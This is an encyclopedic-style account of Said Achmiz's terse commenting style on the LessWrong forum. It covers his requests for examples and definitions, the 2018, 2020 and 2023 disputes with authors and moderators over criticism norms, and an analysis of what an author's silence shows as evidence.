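# Said Achmiz's commenting style on LessWrong: requests for examples, definitions and rigor

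## The commenting style and a 2018 argument about yeast

Said Achmiz is a long-standing commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum for essays and discussion about how to reason well. Other users know him for short requests for an example, a definition or a justification, and for asking further questions when the answer does not satisfy him. This habit set off four long public disputes, in 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2025–26, over how a truth-seeking forum should treat criticism. In August 2025 the head moderator banned him from the whole site for three years.

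The forum grew up around the Sequences, a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its premise has always been that people correct their beliefs by stating them in public and letting others argue. By the mid-2010s the site had fallen into disrepair and many of its writers had moved elsewhere. From about 2017, Oliver Habryka led the team that rebuilt it as LessWrong 2.0. Zack Davis, a frequent author on the site and a friend of Achmiz, recalls in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* that Habryka's plan relied on an essay by Anna Salamon. Salamon wanted one shared conversation in which people could "point out apparent errors" and expect others to answer or take account of them.

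Readers of the new site vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Users with more karma cast stronger votes. Authors with enough karma can also impose an author-level ban, which stops a particular user from commenting on that author's posts.

Achmiz has also helped build websites for the community. He runs readthesequences.com, which presents Yudkowsky's essays, did much of the work on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the forum, and has worked on the design of gwern.net, the site of the essayist Gwern Branwen. In a 2023 remark quoted by Davis, the moderator Ben Pace wrote that nobody outside Yudkowsky's research institute and the company that runs LessWrong had done more to keep the Sequences and the forum alive. Achmiz's influence on the site's culture is harder to measure. In a 2025 reply to the ban announcement, he called it outlandish to rank him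 among the people who had shaped that culture. Habryka answered that he would guess Achmiz ranked about twentieth.

### The forms of comment

Achmiz's shortest critical comments ask for an example, sometimes with just the word "Examples?". In a fuller request from 2018, after a reader complained that his criticisms of a post rested on miscommunication, Achmiz asked which idea in the post he had misunderstood. He asks for definitions in much the same way, though his tone varies. When he came across the phrase "hooking into generators" in a discussion of explanations, he wrote that the terminology was unfamiliar and asked where he could find it explained. When someone suggested that high karma selects for rationality about as well as graduate school selects for mathematical ability, he asked "just what, exactly, do you mean by 'rationality'".

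At other times he quotes two passages from a post, one above the other, and leaves the reader to notice that they conflict. When he thinks an answer fails, he tells its author: "No. Your explanation here is definitely, definitely not adequate."

Davis makes the best case for this commenting style. He thinks most people will claim to follow an idea when they don't, because they fear looking foolish or obstinate, and that Achmiz does not have that fear. Davis once emailed him about the conclusion of a post that readers had misunderstood. Achmiz criticized it, found the proposed rewrite still confusing, and was unmoved when Davis further defended an analogy he was fond of. Davis cut the analogy, and he says the new passage was duller but clearer. In this case, though, Davis had asked for the criticism, wanted it, and was dealing with a friend.

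The moderators were uneasy about Achmiz almost from the start of LessWrong 2.0. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) summarizes an exchange from 2017 in which a moderator named Elizabeth, with his support, told Achmiz roughly that he would be banned unless he changed his behavior. Achmiz replied, again roughly, that changing was not worth it to him and that he would rather not take part at all. He nevertheless kept commenting as before, and the moderators left him alone until the following year.

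### "Zetetic Explanation"

In August 2018 Benjamin Hoffman, who posts as Benquo, published an essay called "Zetetic Explanation". "Zetetic" comes from a Greek word for seeking. Hoffman complained that teachers often explain a thing by supplying the right words for it, instructions for using it, or formulas, none of which connect with how people ordinarily find their way around the world. A zetetic explanation would include the inquiry that first led people to the thing.

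Hoffman's example was yeast. His mother had learned at school how bread is made but did not really know what yeast was, so he began further back. Grasses store energy in their seeds, and humans bred grasses with fatter seeds. Microbes live wherever such energy leaks out, and some of them make wet flour tastier and easier to digest. People learned to save a little of a good batch to start the next. In the nineteenth century they isolated the yeast from the rest of the culture, which made it possible to standardize baking. Hoffman also gave a one-sentence method for a sourdough starter (flour and water, covered, with more of each every day until it bubbles). He called such explanations "empowering" because readers can check them against facts and their own experience, and because they show that ordinary people can discover things. The moderators chose the post for the site's curated selection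 but cautioned that the concept was still in an early, poetic phase.

Achmiz's first comment quoted two passages by Hoffman and added "Hm." below them. In one, Hoffman criticized conventional explanations for having no connection to "the ordinary means by which they navigate their lives". In the other, he criticized his school chemistry for having nothing to do with the skills in "time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories".

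Hoffman asked Achmiz for his best guess at what the passages meant. Achmiz said he had assumed Hoffman meant what he wrote, which he called "just contradictory" rather than mysterious. He argued that time travel does not happen, that Crusoe is a character in a novel, and that the skills of such characters have little to do with ordinary life. He added that the yeast example illustrated the same fault.

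Hoffman answered that these stories set a useful standard of knowledge. In them, knowing about a thing means being able to make it again from scratch, or at least having an idea of how to learn to. He said his mother's schooling had fallen short of that standard because it left out the crucial fact that yeast is already on the flour, but that his own explanation was adequate. Achmiz called it "definitely, definitely not adequate". He argued that Hoffman had never had to reinvent the yeast sold in shops, so the explanation had been tested only on whether it made for fun reading.

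Another commenter then asked why the adequacy of the yeast story mattered, given that the post was about a style of explaining. Hoffman granted that nobody could isolate supermarket yeast by following his explanation, but said he had only meant to describe what yeast does in bread. In a long reply, Achmiz asked for recipes that used no bought yeast for challah, a wheat and rye "black bread", brioche and pizza dough, with results indistinguishable from the usual ones. He asked why dough should rise at all, what the two other common ways of leavening it are, and why bakers do not use those for bread. He also asked what the post now enabled him to do, since he said he could already make sourdough and could have done so while believing that flour and water turn into a starter by magic.

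Hoffman answered, "For one thing, make hard cider from nothing but fresh apples." Achmiz searched the post for "cider" and "apples", reported no hits, and cited a cider-making site whose instructions called for brewing yeast. Hoffman asked where he thought commercial yeast came from. Achmiz answered with Hoffman's joke from the post, that it came from temples called laboratories, tended by a "mysterious Scientific-Industrial priesthood". Hoffman said that Achmiz seemed to be sarcastically trying to misunderstand, and that he would not engage further.

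### Whether the objection was right

Achmiz had the better argument about cider. A reader who followed Hoffman's account and left apples lying about would probably make something unpleasant and then look up instructions, which they could have done at the start. One commenter pointed out that a page Achmiz had linked seemed to treat wild yeast as a problem of taste, not safety. Achmiz said he had linked it only to show that the results would disappoint, although the comment with the link had also warned of food poisoning.

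The bread test is less fair. By Hoffman's own chronology, people leavened bread long before anyone isolated yeast, so requiring loaves indistinguishable from those made with shop-bought yeast means requiring him to reproduce modern baking. The standard is unambiguous, as Achmiz said in its defense, but Hoffman had not promised new recipes. In the post, he had called zetetic explanations empowering because readers can check them and can see themselves as capable of inquiry. He weakened his position by accepting the harder test and offering cider as his answer.

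The questions about leavening are a stronger criticism. Achmiz held that a satisfying explanation should include why people use one thing and not the alternatives, and Hoffman doesn't discuss the alternatives to yeast. That is a real gap in a piece written to show what good explanation looks like.

None of this answers the reply that the post was about explanation, not baking. Vaniver, a user who tried to mediate, made that reply most fully. He read Hoffman as distinguishing explanations that help people use a tool from those that help them invent one. As an example, he described housemates who had no potato masher and were struggling with a fork until he told them to use a glass. He had worked out the trick himself from what the job required.

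Achmiz answered this too, by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. Some build a unified picture of the world, and he argued that these are valuable but need great breadth and detail before anyone can use them. Others are practical, narrow and specific. "Attempting to combine these things yields insight porn," he wrote, meaning prose that gives the pleasure of understanding without the substance. His example of a practical explanation was how to make vanilla extract at home. Most flavor extracts are flavor compounds dissolved in alcohol, which is an excellent solvent, so you can slice some vanilla beans and leave them in vodka for several months.

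That example counts against his argument, at least in part, because it derives a procedure from a general fact about solvents, which is close to what Hoffman and Vaniver were praising. It omits the history, and Achmiz argued persuasively that the history often contributes nothing.

Achmiz was also persuasive about how easily people mistake a plausible story for knowledge. A commenter who wanted to help explained the potato trick by saying that potatoes are tough, so one needs a heavy tool, and a glass is heavy. Achmiz pointed out that people boil potatoes before mashing them, and that a glass works because its base is broad, flat and easy to press straight down. A fork with a solid lead core would work no better than an ordinary one. The commenter had given the sort of explanation that Hoffman's post recommended, and a quick test in a kitchen would have shown it was wrong. The mistake shows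 that Hoffman had given readers no way to tell a good zetetic explanation from a bad one, though it doesn't show that his category is empty. Vaniver agreed that this worry was "interesting and important".

Vaniver also remarked that the opening "Hm." comment was a poor pointer to the argument about insight porn. About seven years later, when the two men resumed the thread, Hoffman conceded the complaint that the comment did contain. He agreed that castaways and time travelers were bad examples, and said that if he were writing the piece again he would make the contrast between them and his real examples much more explicit.

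### The warning over interpretive labor

During the argument, Ben Pace posted a note saying that its dynamics made him uneasy, then wrote a long comment to Achmiz. He began by trying to restate Achmiz's view in terms Achmiz would accept. He agreed that standards on the internet, and on LessWrong, were too low. But he thought the site first needed people willing to publish unfinished ideas, and that comments like Achmiz's would drive them away before the moderators had built a better way to evaluate their writing. He called the long comment on bread "quite interesting", but said the three comments before it were snarky and asked Hoffman for a great deal of work that Achmiz showed no sign of sharing.

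People in the thread called that work interpretive labor, meaning the effort of figuring out what another person means or making oneself easy to understand. About a week later, Pace gave Achmiz an official warning for causing "a significant number of negative experiences" among authors and commenters. If another writer had a long exchange with Achmiz in which Achmiz mainly asked for interpretive labor and gave none back, Achmiz would get a second warning and a one-month suspension. Pace added that almost anyone else would have been suspended, and eventually banned, long before, and that he had given a lot of weight to Achmiz's work on the community's websites.

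Achmiz readily agreed that he had asked Hoffman to do work he would not do himself, but he saw nothing wrong with this, since the person who proposes an idea is responsible for defending it. (He later made the stronger, general claim that authors ought to answer such questions.) He argued that if every criticism had to be an essay, most critics would say nothing. A brief comment could also show other readers that they were not alone in their doubts, or break a tacit agreement to keep quiet about a flaw, and helping the author was not his main aim. He proposed that discussion be gentle on personal blogs, and that anything an author allowed onto the front page be open to full scrutiny.

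Achmiz was scathing about interpretive labor. Pace had by his own account spent hours on his restatement, and Achmiz thought it worse than the original in almost every way. He argued that it was more efficient to respond to the plain meaning of what someone had written and let them correct any misreading. If he was only moderately sure what a claim meant, he would state his reading and then say why he thought the claim was wrong.

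This scheme is reasonable, and it is the best argument against his first comment. Both versions have the critic say what is wrong and give reasons, and "Hm." does neither. Hoffman objected on similar grounds. Saying that he disagreed with Pace as well, he told Achmiz that the trouble was sarcasm, exaggerated versions of his claims, and a refusal to say plainly what the piece had got wrong, rather than severity or high standards. He could have answered a comment saying that one claim contradicted another, but having to guess at the criticism meant signing up for "infinite amounts of interpretive labor".

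Seven years later, Habryka cited the thread as evidence for the ban. He wrote that Achmiz had, as far as he could tell, refused "to do much cognitive labor in the rest of the thread" until Hoffman ran out of energy. Achmiz counted over a dozen comments he had written on the substance of the post after his opening one, almost 6,000 words in total, excluding the argument about moderation. He wrote some of those words after Hoffman had withdrawn, and a word count doesn't measure whether a critic has tried to understand an author. But his long comment on bread, which took thought, came before Hoffman withdrew.

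In private messages from 2018, which Hoffman published in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025), Habryka told Hoffman that he liked one of these comments, apparently the long one, and had wanted to encourage Achmiz to develop it into a post. In the same message he said that he liked none of the others and would have preferred, on balance, that Achmiz had not commented at all. He therefore already had a low opinion of the exchange in 2018. His charge of little cognitive labor is still wrong as he worded it. Pace's narrower charge, that Achmiz had put little effort into making his objection clear to the man he was questioning, fits the opening comments well.

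### Hoffman's later view

Hoffman was angry in 2018 and announced that he would delete any future comments by Achmiz that were as annoying as the first few. He then added an update saying he hadn't done so, because deleting something good seemed like a big loss. In the private messages he called Achmiz's contribution "bad on net but with many specific good points", and wondered whether Achmiz was reacting to some real problem on the site that he could not quite name.

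In July 2025, when the moderators were considering a ban, Hoffman still disliked the style. He wrote that Achmiz was annoying, rude to others yet sensitive to insults himself, and that he demanded rigor without much sense of which demands mattered. Hoffman had asked Davis for a list of Achmiz's best comments and found nearly all of them procedural. He applied Achmiz's own "show me the cake" principle, a demand for results, to Achmiz and wrote, "I don't see the cake there." He said a comment that changed his mind about something important would have far outweighed the annoyance, but he had not received one. He also suspected that Achmiz had distracted him from a pretty good comment by Douglas Knight.

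Hoffman still opposed the ban. He thought it was "stupid", though not exactly wrong, because commenters who flatter the powerful and attack only approved targets do much more harm to thinking on a forum, and there are many more of them. He was less sure what an author should do with doubtful criticism. He wrote to Davis that Achmiz was right in principle that one can simply filter out unhelpful questions, but that filtering takes effort and requires prejudice. He thought the problem was worth investigating rather than suppressing.

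## The 2020 argument over whether authors must answer questions

At New Year 2020 Vaniver, by then a site moderator, published *Circling as Cousin to Rationality*. Circling is a group exercise in which people talk about what they notice and feel toward one another as it happens. Some systematic thinkers on the forum could not see why others cared about it so much, and Vaniver wanted to give them a better answer than "try it". He based his argument on a saying popular on the site, that whatever the truth can destroy should be destroyed, and proposed the same for authenticity.

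Achmiz asked Vaniver what he meant by "authentic" and "authenticity", adding that he had not seen the terms, as Vaniver used them, explained on LessWrong. Readers began to downvote the two-sentence comment, and Habryka said he was one of them. He could not remember any thread, out of at least a dozen, in which a question of this type from Achmiz had been worth the author's time. He had nothing against requests for clarification in general, but he disliked requests that neither offered a guess at the meaning nor stated a problem with the usual one. He was confident that Achmiz could find a plausible reading of "authenticity" if he set a timer for five minutes.

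Habryka had linked five earlier questions as examples. Another user checked them and found that in four cases someone had supplied a definition, which Achmiz either accepted or did not pursue. In the fifth, nobody had answered. The user agreed that one thread did look like the long, fruitless exchange Habryka described. Five threads are a small sample, but Habryka had picked them to support his complaint, and most did not support it.

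Achmiz also thought Habryka was contradicting himself. Habryka had first called such meanings straightforward, then said that an answer Achmiz would accept usually took at least half an hour. Both statements can be true, because people comfortably use words they would struggle to define. But if "authenticity" was that kind of word, asking about it was reasonable, especially when the whole post depended on it.

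Vaniver agreed that the post needed an explanation, but he had already edited it after a fuller comment by the user nshepperd showed him how much of the argument depended on the undefined word. He found that comment more useful than Achmiz's because it was specific. He also pointed out that nshepperd's guess happened to be right, and that an equally precise wrong guess could have been worse than a vague request to say more. Habryka had offered even odds that Vaniver saw Achmiz's question as at least somewhat of an attack. Vaniver said he took both comments as benign, and that nshepperd's was the more aggressive.

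The question still took up people's time. A user called T3t spent an hour trying to explain the concept to Achmiz, who was not satisfied, and Habryka estimated that the two of them had spent at least an hour and a half in total. By then most of the discussion was about how people should behave on LessWrong, so the moderators moved it to a separate page, *Meta discussion from Circling as Cousin to Rationality*.

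### The obligation to respond

Achmiz began from the claim that a request for clarification is neither an attack nor a critique. In his view, if a post is sound but unclear in places, a reader asks, the author answers, and the matter ends. The author needs to defend the post only if that process fails. Achmiz expected a conscientious author to thank the reader and add the missing definition to the post.

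Achmiz argued that if nobody answers a simple request to define a term or give an example, "the author should be interpreted as ignorant". He called this a correct principle for any author and any questioner, and denied that it was a quirk of his own style. When Habryka objected that many people lack the time or find commenters exhausting, Achmiz replied that such people should not post on a discussion forum. He thought that treating the questions as optional showed a low standard of intellectual honesty.

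Habryka asked where authors' obligation to answer questions came from. Achmiz said it came from the same place as the duties to provide evidence, cite sources and correct factual errors. He argued that people who accept such duties reliably get closer to the truth, while those who reject them reliably fall into error.

Achmiz qualified the claim the same day, saying that the author did not have to reply under the comment itself. A later post could take up the question, or the author or someone else could link to an answer elsewhere. Another person could also answer, provided the author gave some sign of agreeing. This did little to persuade Habryka, because the options that left the work to the author seemed to him about as burdensome as writing a reply.

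In 2023 Achmiz went further, writing that people who thought a comment of his was bad should "by all means downvote and ignore" it, along with any follow-up claiming they had to reply. Davis quotes this in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* and complains that Habryka's ban announcement cited the 2020 claim without the same-day clarification. Davis reconciles the two statements by saying that Achmiz regards simple requests for definitions and examples as productive, so permission to ignore unproductive comments does not normally cover them.

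Davis is right that any fair account of Achmiz's view should include the clarification. But his reconciliation leaves a practical problem, because authors and critics often disagree about whether a question is productive. Under the 2023 statement, the author decides. In 2020, however, Achmiz had told authors who would not engage that they should not post, and someone who had read only that could fairly conclude that he expected an answer.

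### Habryka's reply

Habryka denied that LessWrong had ever had such a norm. A past commenter called curi had claimed that authors owed answers to criticism, and almost everyone had rejected the claim. Yudkowsky had answered only a small fraction of the comments he received, and had very rarely answered the kind Achmiz wrote. Habryka asked whether readers should therefore consider him ignorant. Achmiz said they should in some cases but not in most, because Yudkowsky had usually dealt with the question in one of the other ways.

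Habryka's more serious point was that authors felt they had to answer everything. He said this was the main complaint in the team's interviews with users, a leading reason the site's best contributors stayed away, and the main reason Yudkowsky had stopped taking part. He wanted a culture in which an author could leave a question unanswered without much social penalty, rather than a rule enforced by moderators.

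Achmiz accepted this account of Yudkowsky's reasons but thought the decision had been a mistake. He considered the Sequences far better than what Yudkowsky later wrote on Facebook, and argued that writers whom nobody questions get worse, like successful novelists whose editors no longer dare to cut their work. He thought he should perhaps lower his opinion of an author's ideas if the author stayed away to avoid defining terms or giving examples. Habryka cited *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book Yudkowsky had written without any online discussion, which Habryka thought was as good as Yudkowsky's other work. He added that good authors have to write something before anyone can benefit from questioning it.

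Neither man could show what Yudkowsky would have written under different conditions. One commenter gave a reason to doubt Habryka's explanation. The team had already changed the site at Yudkowsky's request, but he had not come back, and he had since moved much of his activity to Twitter, where the discussion was even worse. That history makes it less likely that a change in commenting norms would have brought him back, but it has little bearing on the other authors in the interviews.

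One commenter responded to the interviews by saying that they sometimes ignored questions without significant social consequences and had seen others do the same. They asked Habryka for quotations from authors who felt otherwise, and could recall only one user who felt bound to answer all critical comments, apparently because of temperament. This testimony shows that at least some people on the site could decline to answer, but someone who ignores questions easily is poorly placed to notice what newer or more anxious writers feel. A later post on the site, *Obligated to Respond*, calls the common advice that one can just ignore a comment a little naïve.

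Habryka proposed a board or court of respected members to settle the norm. Achmiz thought this unnecessary. He said he would stop commenting in this way on posts like Vaniver's because Habryka had asked him to.

### What silence shows

Much of the dispute is about what readers may infer when an author does not reply. Suppose 100 authors describe a phenomenon, 30 of them have no examples of it, and a reader asks each author for one. Of the 30 without examples, 24 (80%) stay silent. Of the 70 with examples, 35 (half) also stay silent, because they are busy, bored or missed the question. So 24 of the 59 silent authors, or about 41%, have no examples.

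The silence has raised the probability that the author has no examples from 30% to 41%, so it is evidence. Davis defends this part of Achmiz's position, arguing that a norm against treating silence as evidence would require readers to believe something false. But the same calculation counts against the stronger claim that readers should presume ignorance, since they would be wrong about 59% of the time.

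The result depends on how often authors reply when they have an answer. The table keeps the starting figure at 30% and varies how often they reply.

| Illustrative case | Silent if they have no examples | Silent if they have examples | Chance of no examples, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who answer about half the time | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| Busy authors who rarely reply | 95% | 90% | 31% |
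| Authors who answer nearly every question they can | 80% | 10% | 77% |

Silence from a busy author is almost no evidence of ignorance, and Yudkowsky was close to this case by Habryka's description. If an author usually answers, it is reasonable to presume that silence means ignorance. With these starting figures, ignorance is the likelier explanation for silence only if fewer than about 34% of authors who have examples would stay silent.

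The user clone of saturn, who had defended Achmiz's questions, reached much the same view without using numbers. He wrote that when an author didn't reply at all, he concluded only that the author had a busy life, but he took it as strong evidence when an author went back and forth with a questioner and never directly answered. He also wanted the conclusion to be that the post was less trustworthy, rather than that the author was ignorant. Habryka agreed with that version but expected to disagree about the size of the effect.

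The new wording is better. Achmiz allowed that another reader could supply the example, but a good example from someone else shows only that the phenomenon is real, not whether the author knew of a case. A missing definition can also make a post less useful even when its author could easily have written one.

Achmiz argued in 2023 that he could not create this kind of pressure, since readers form their own judgments of a post whether or not he wants them to. Readers do draw their own inferences from an author's silence, but they are less independent in the standard they judge by. A prominent commenter who declares that silent authors should count as ignorant is trying to influence that standard.

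Vaniver worried less about unanswered questions because he expected readers to judge whether a question mattered. If everyone else knew what "authenticity" meant, ignoring Achmiz's question would do Vaniver little harm, but if many readers were confused, they would see the question as pertinent. He also wanted authors to be free to say that they were assuming certain knowledge and would not explain it, and readers would think less of the post if the assumption was absurd. Saying so would take one sentence, and readers would not have to interpret silence.

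### "Sealioning"

Duncan Sabien, another frequent author, thought Habryka was using too many words to describe the pattern he objected to. He suggested saying that threads Achmiz opened this way turned out to be "sealioning" more often than other people's did. The word is internet slang for persistent, polite, unwanted questioning, and comes from a comic in which a sea lion intrudes on a private conversation and follows the speakers home. Sabien added that naming a problem does not solve it, and that the hard part is deciding which comments the name fits.

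Davis replied that where he came from, people considered the word anti-intellectual because it treats a request for dialogue as aggression. Achmiz called its sincere use an infallible sign of bad faith. Habryka had first seen the term the day before. He thought it roughly described how people experienced Achmiz, whatever Achmiz intended, but that it was better not to apply it to a person.

A moderator who looked into the term decided that Sabien had proposed it in good faith but that it was a bad choice. The comic depends on trespass, and commenting on a public front page is not trespassing. The moderator kept one part of the idea, pressing reasoned argument on someone who has not agreed to take part in it. Achmiz thought that anyone who posts on a discussion forum has agreed to take part, so the new word did not resolve this disagreement.

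Another critic used the phrase "weaponized bafflement" for Achmiz's habit of professing to have no idea what someone could mean when a few guesses seemed easy to make. Vaniver was more charitable, suggesting that T3t's guess at the meaning of "authentic" might have missed something the post needed. T3t and Vaniver could then have wrongly believed they understood each other. Achmiz would have avoided that mistake by refusing to pretend he understood.

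### Strategic ambiguity

In 2020 Habryka also complained that authors could not tell what Achmiz's questions were for. He said that probably around a dozen authors had told him much the same story. They took a question from Achmiz as curiosity and tried to help him, then realized many comments later that he wanted them to defend their reasoning in public. They often felt they could have done so if they had known. Achmiz called this a false dichotomy. He said that a question about a term becomes a critique only if the author cannot answer it, and that he had no way of knowing that before he asked.

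One commenter tried to help by rewriting the question about authenticity, adding that the terms seemed central to the argument and that any guess would probably be a poor one. The commenter felt that the new version sounded less hostile, without quite knowing why, and compared the additions to saying "please". Achmiz objected that the additions told readers nothing new and made a short comment at least three times as long. He also believed that people who saw an attack in the question would still see one however he phrased it.

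In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Habryka wrote that each of Achmiz's questions could be read either as curiosity or as an attempt to expose the author, and that when anyone objected to the second reading, Achmiz could fall back on the first. Habryka thought this ambiguity was more likely a strategy than obliviousness.

Habryka conceded that good mathematics departments rely on similar questions. Someone at a seminar who asks how the speaker got from a lemma to the next step may be confused or may have spotted a hole in the proof. Habryka considered this healthy because the setting keeps it in check. Tone of voice usually shows which kind of question it is. A person who has plainly seen the flaw but insists on drawing it out through questions loses standing over time, and one who keeps interrupting with easy questions is soon asked to interrupt less. On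 a forum there is only text, people come and go, and a thread can branch without limit. Habryka added that very few people are still voting deep in a thread, so an author cannot tell what the wider readership thinks. Since he also believed that answering took about five times as long as asking, he saw no natural limit to the burden of answering.

The comparison explains well why the same habit might be harmless in a seminar and exhausting online, but it doesn't show that Achmiz was hiding his purpose. Without tone of voice, a critic can conceal an accusation, but an author can also read one into a sincere question. Habryka's own wrong guess about Vaniver shows how easily that happens.

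Habryka drew a conclusion about punishment from this difficulty, using a standard argument from the economics of crime. If an offense brings a gain *g* and the offender gets caught with probability *p*, a punishment *c* deters only when *p* × *c* is greater than *g*, so offenses that are hard to catch need harsher penalties. Habryka held that veiled aggression is hard to catch and even harder to prove to a skeptical audience. But the formula leaves out mistaken convictions. When observers cannot reliably tell a veiled attack from a plain question, a harsher penalty also does more harm to people who were only asking.

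Davis replied that asking is fairer than accusing. He cited an author who mentioned having heard of some awful real-world cases. Achmiz asked the author to name a few. Davis said Achmiz may well have suspected a bluff, but telling the author so would have been worse, because an accusation is more unpleasant to receive than a question and "the author might not be bluffing".

This seems right for a first question, because the critic does not yet know whether examples exist and asking is the easiest way to find out. Asking works less well once an author has answered and Achmiz has rejected the answer, because by then he can say what he thinks is wrong with it. Besides asking a bare question or accusing the author of bluffing, a critic can explain why the answer matters and what would be a problem without it, as nshepperd did under Vaniver's post, though the critic risks guessing wrong.

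## The 2023 argument over the comment “Examples?”

In early 2023 Duncan Sabien, who had brought up the word "sealioning" three years earlier, published *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a short list of guidelines for clear thinking and collaborative truth-seeking. Achmiz criticized it in the comments, and the two argued again under a reply by Davis. Sabien then said goodbye to Achmiz and, apparently at the same time, banned him from commenting on his posts. When another user suggested making the guidelines a standard for the whole site, Achmiz objected that some users could not discuss them.

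Sabien next published *Killing Socrates* (2023), whose subtitle refers to "the willful destruction of gardens of collaborative inquiry". He did not name Achmiz, but commenters soon did, and Achmiz could not reply to them on that page.

In the essay, Sabien imagines an Athenian official who believes that the city will survive only as long as people trust its institutions. The official would want people who build things to get more credit than people who sit back and criticize, since people follow incentives. In this story, Socrates got around this and gained status without contributing anything. He attacked other people's claims and made none of his own, so they had to explain every word. If someone told him that only a fool would need the word "annoying" explained, he agreed that he was a fool and asked again.

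Sabien thought a city needs one or two people like Socrates to point out obvious problems that others won't mention, but saw a danger in the young copying them. He argued that once critics exceed some fairly small share of the population, the most sensitive builders leave. That raises the ratio of critics to builders, which drives out the next most sensitive. Sabien took much of this from a comment by Vaniver, who had asked authors what would get them to write more on LessWrong. They told him harsh comments were a huge drawback, and the commenter they complained about most did not write posts.

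Some readers recognized the spiral. One had founded a summer program connected to the community and quit after two years, worn down by people who criticized and did not help. The same person later built another program with people who had never heard of rationality, and found them respectful and useful. An anonymous user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site, reposted the essay there and said they had more or less stopped posting on both forums for exactly Sabien's reasons. (On LessWrong, one of the first long comments began by correcting his plural, "Socrati".)

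These accounts make the spiral believable, but Sabien's argument is about the proportion of critics, so it justifies acting against one critic only if others are copying him. Gwern Branwen, whose website Achmiz helped design, wrote during the dispute that asking for examples was one of the skills the rebuilt site lacked most. If he was right, few people were copying Achmiz's requests for examples.

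Another user, gjm, then posted an essay about one of the disputed guidelines. In the comments, Achmiz and Sabien argued over whether Sabien opposed asking for examples at all. The moderators met for about two hours, and one of them, Raymond Arnold, opened a public inquiry with *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads* (2023).

### When to question an idea

Sabien had complained that critics treated half-baked ideas as harmful when they could have helped develop them. One commenter proposed letting authors label their posts as half-baked, which would allow only criticism that came with a real effort to improve the post, or fully baked, which would allow any criticism. Habryka thought the time to scrutinize a post was the site's annual review, when users look back and decide which posts have held up. He was sad that Achmiz had taken so little part in the review, because he thought Achmiz's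 probing would suit it well.

Achmiz apologized for his absence, saying that his free time came and went and that the review asked people to consider too many posts at once. But he thought the review came far too late to be the main test, and he drew a comparison with usability work. Designers do a formative evaluation while they are still developing a product, starting with paper sketches, so that they can drop a bad plan before putting much work into it. By the time of the summative evaluation, the product is nearly finished and they can fix only small things. He argued that readers should likewise ask whether an idea is coherent before a dozen later posts depend on it.

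He was right that questions do less good when they are delayed. That doesn't depend on his motives, which another commenter thought less of because he had written no reviews in 2020, 2021 or 2022.

A commenter who had written several popular reviews agreed that LessWrong needed better formative evaluation but did not think Achmiz was supplying it. They wanted critics to check sources, bring evidence, or explain how an ambiguous word could mislead someone. In one case, a post on light stimulation had quoted a claim that LEDs on a beanie greatly increased productivity, but the research behind it used a medical laser at a precise wavelength and found limited, inconsistent benefits. In another, Scott Alexander had reported the clearest results of a beetle study and left out the ambiguous ones. Both authors already had an example, so finding these problems required reading the research rather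 than asking "Examples?"

Achmiz replied that a question is one part of an evaluation that many people carry out together, and that comparing it with a complete analysis is like comparing a piston with a car. That is a fair answer to the complaint that his comments were incomplete, but the reviewer also complained that they stopped anyone from completing the evaluation. The reviewer argued that most people will never get over their tendency to feel attacked, and that a comment that sets it off destroys the chance of a useful formative evaluation "very reliably". Ignoring the comment is about as hard as not feeling insulted by it.

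The reviewer compared Achmiz's smaller questions to looking for loose change on the sidewalk. Achmiz disagreed, because a question of a few words can direct a whole discussion to the gap where it will do the most good. The reviewer answered that value per word was the wrong measure, since a two-word obscenity does a lot of harm. In the reviewer's view, a comment that hurts has to do a lot of good in total to make up for it.

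### Three authors without examples

Achmiz then described three scenarios to show when the question hurts. In each, someone publishes a post without examples, and the first comment is "Examples?".

One tentative author has made clear that she is exploring an idea and could be completely wrong. The question "Examples?" does not insult her. She replies that she has no examples yet and was hoping readers might know of some, or could tell her why there cannot be any.

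Another author confidently presents his idea as a model of the world he will stand behind. He has examples but left them out to keep the post short. When asked for them, he isn't insulted either. He lists three, and the discussion moves on to whether they support his idea.

The last author is just as confident but has no examples. Achmiz pointed out that even here the comment is not an accusation that she has none. The request becomes an indictment only "retroactively", once her silence or admission shows readers that she has no examples and nobody else can supply one. She will probably feel insulted. Achmiz held that this is her own fault for writing the post as she did, just as it would be if someone had pointed out an error in her analysis. He advised authors to write so that the question could not insult them, which he thought better than learning to bear the insult.

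It is good advice, and one sentence admitting that an idea is speculative would usually be enough to follow it. The scenarios are less convincing as an account of how authors feel, because each of the first two ends after one friendly reply. Sabien said that in his recent experience, calling a post half-baked had not made the comments gentler. Arnold described a thread about circling in which Achmiz had asked when social manipulation could be good. Two users, Qiaochu and Sarah Constantin, gave examples, and Achmiz questioned these and doubted the experience behind them, in a way that Arnold thought was frustrating to answer.

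Critics must be free to reject bad examples. But Qiaochu and Constantin gave examples, as the confident, prepared author does in the scenario, and it did not go smoothly. Someone who has watched a thread like that might dread being asked for examples even with three good ones ready.

### Asking for examples and only asking for examples

Sabien thought Achmiz was contradicting himself. A few days earlier, Achmiz had linked to several of his own "Examples?" comments as instances of criticism, which he defined as pointing to a flaw or gap, or suggesting an important improvement. Now he said that the question did not call out a flaw unless the examples turned out not to exist. Sabien accused him of making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one whenever challenged.

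Another commenter noticed the "or" in the definition. A question can suggest an improvement without alleging a flaw, so the two statements are consistent. But Achmiz had also written that such questions point to "a critical lacuna in the discussion". A confident post without examples has that gap even if its author could give some, so the author is right to hear some criticism in the question.

The argument under gjm's essay began when Achmiz listed "don't ask people for examples of their claims" among the bad norms he said people were proposing. gjm called this a straw man. Achmiz replied that Sabien wanted critics to do at least half the work of closing the gap between themselves and the author, and that a comment asking only for examples plainly did not meet that standard. Sabien denied holding any such view and called Achmiz's supporting links a blatant falsehood.

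Vaniver thought that both men had been imprecise, and compared the dispute to an argument about breakfast. If Achmiz ate only cereal and Sabien called that unhealthy, it would be wrong to say that Sabien was against cereal, since he might like it as part of a balanced breakfast. But Sabien would also be wrong to ignore that they were arguing about eating cereal by itself. Vaniver found that all four of Achmiz's links supported the claim that Sabien objected to *only* asking for examples, but that none supported the claim as Achmiz had worded it. Achmiz agreed that his original phrase was a straw man if taken literally, and that he should have said so at once, but he stood by the narrower claim.

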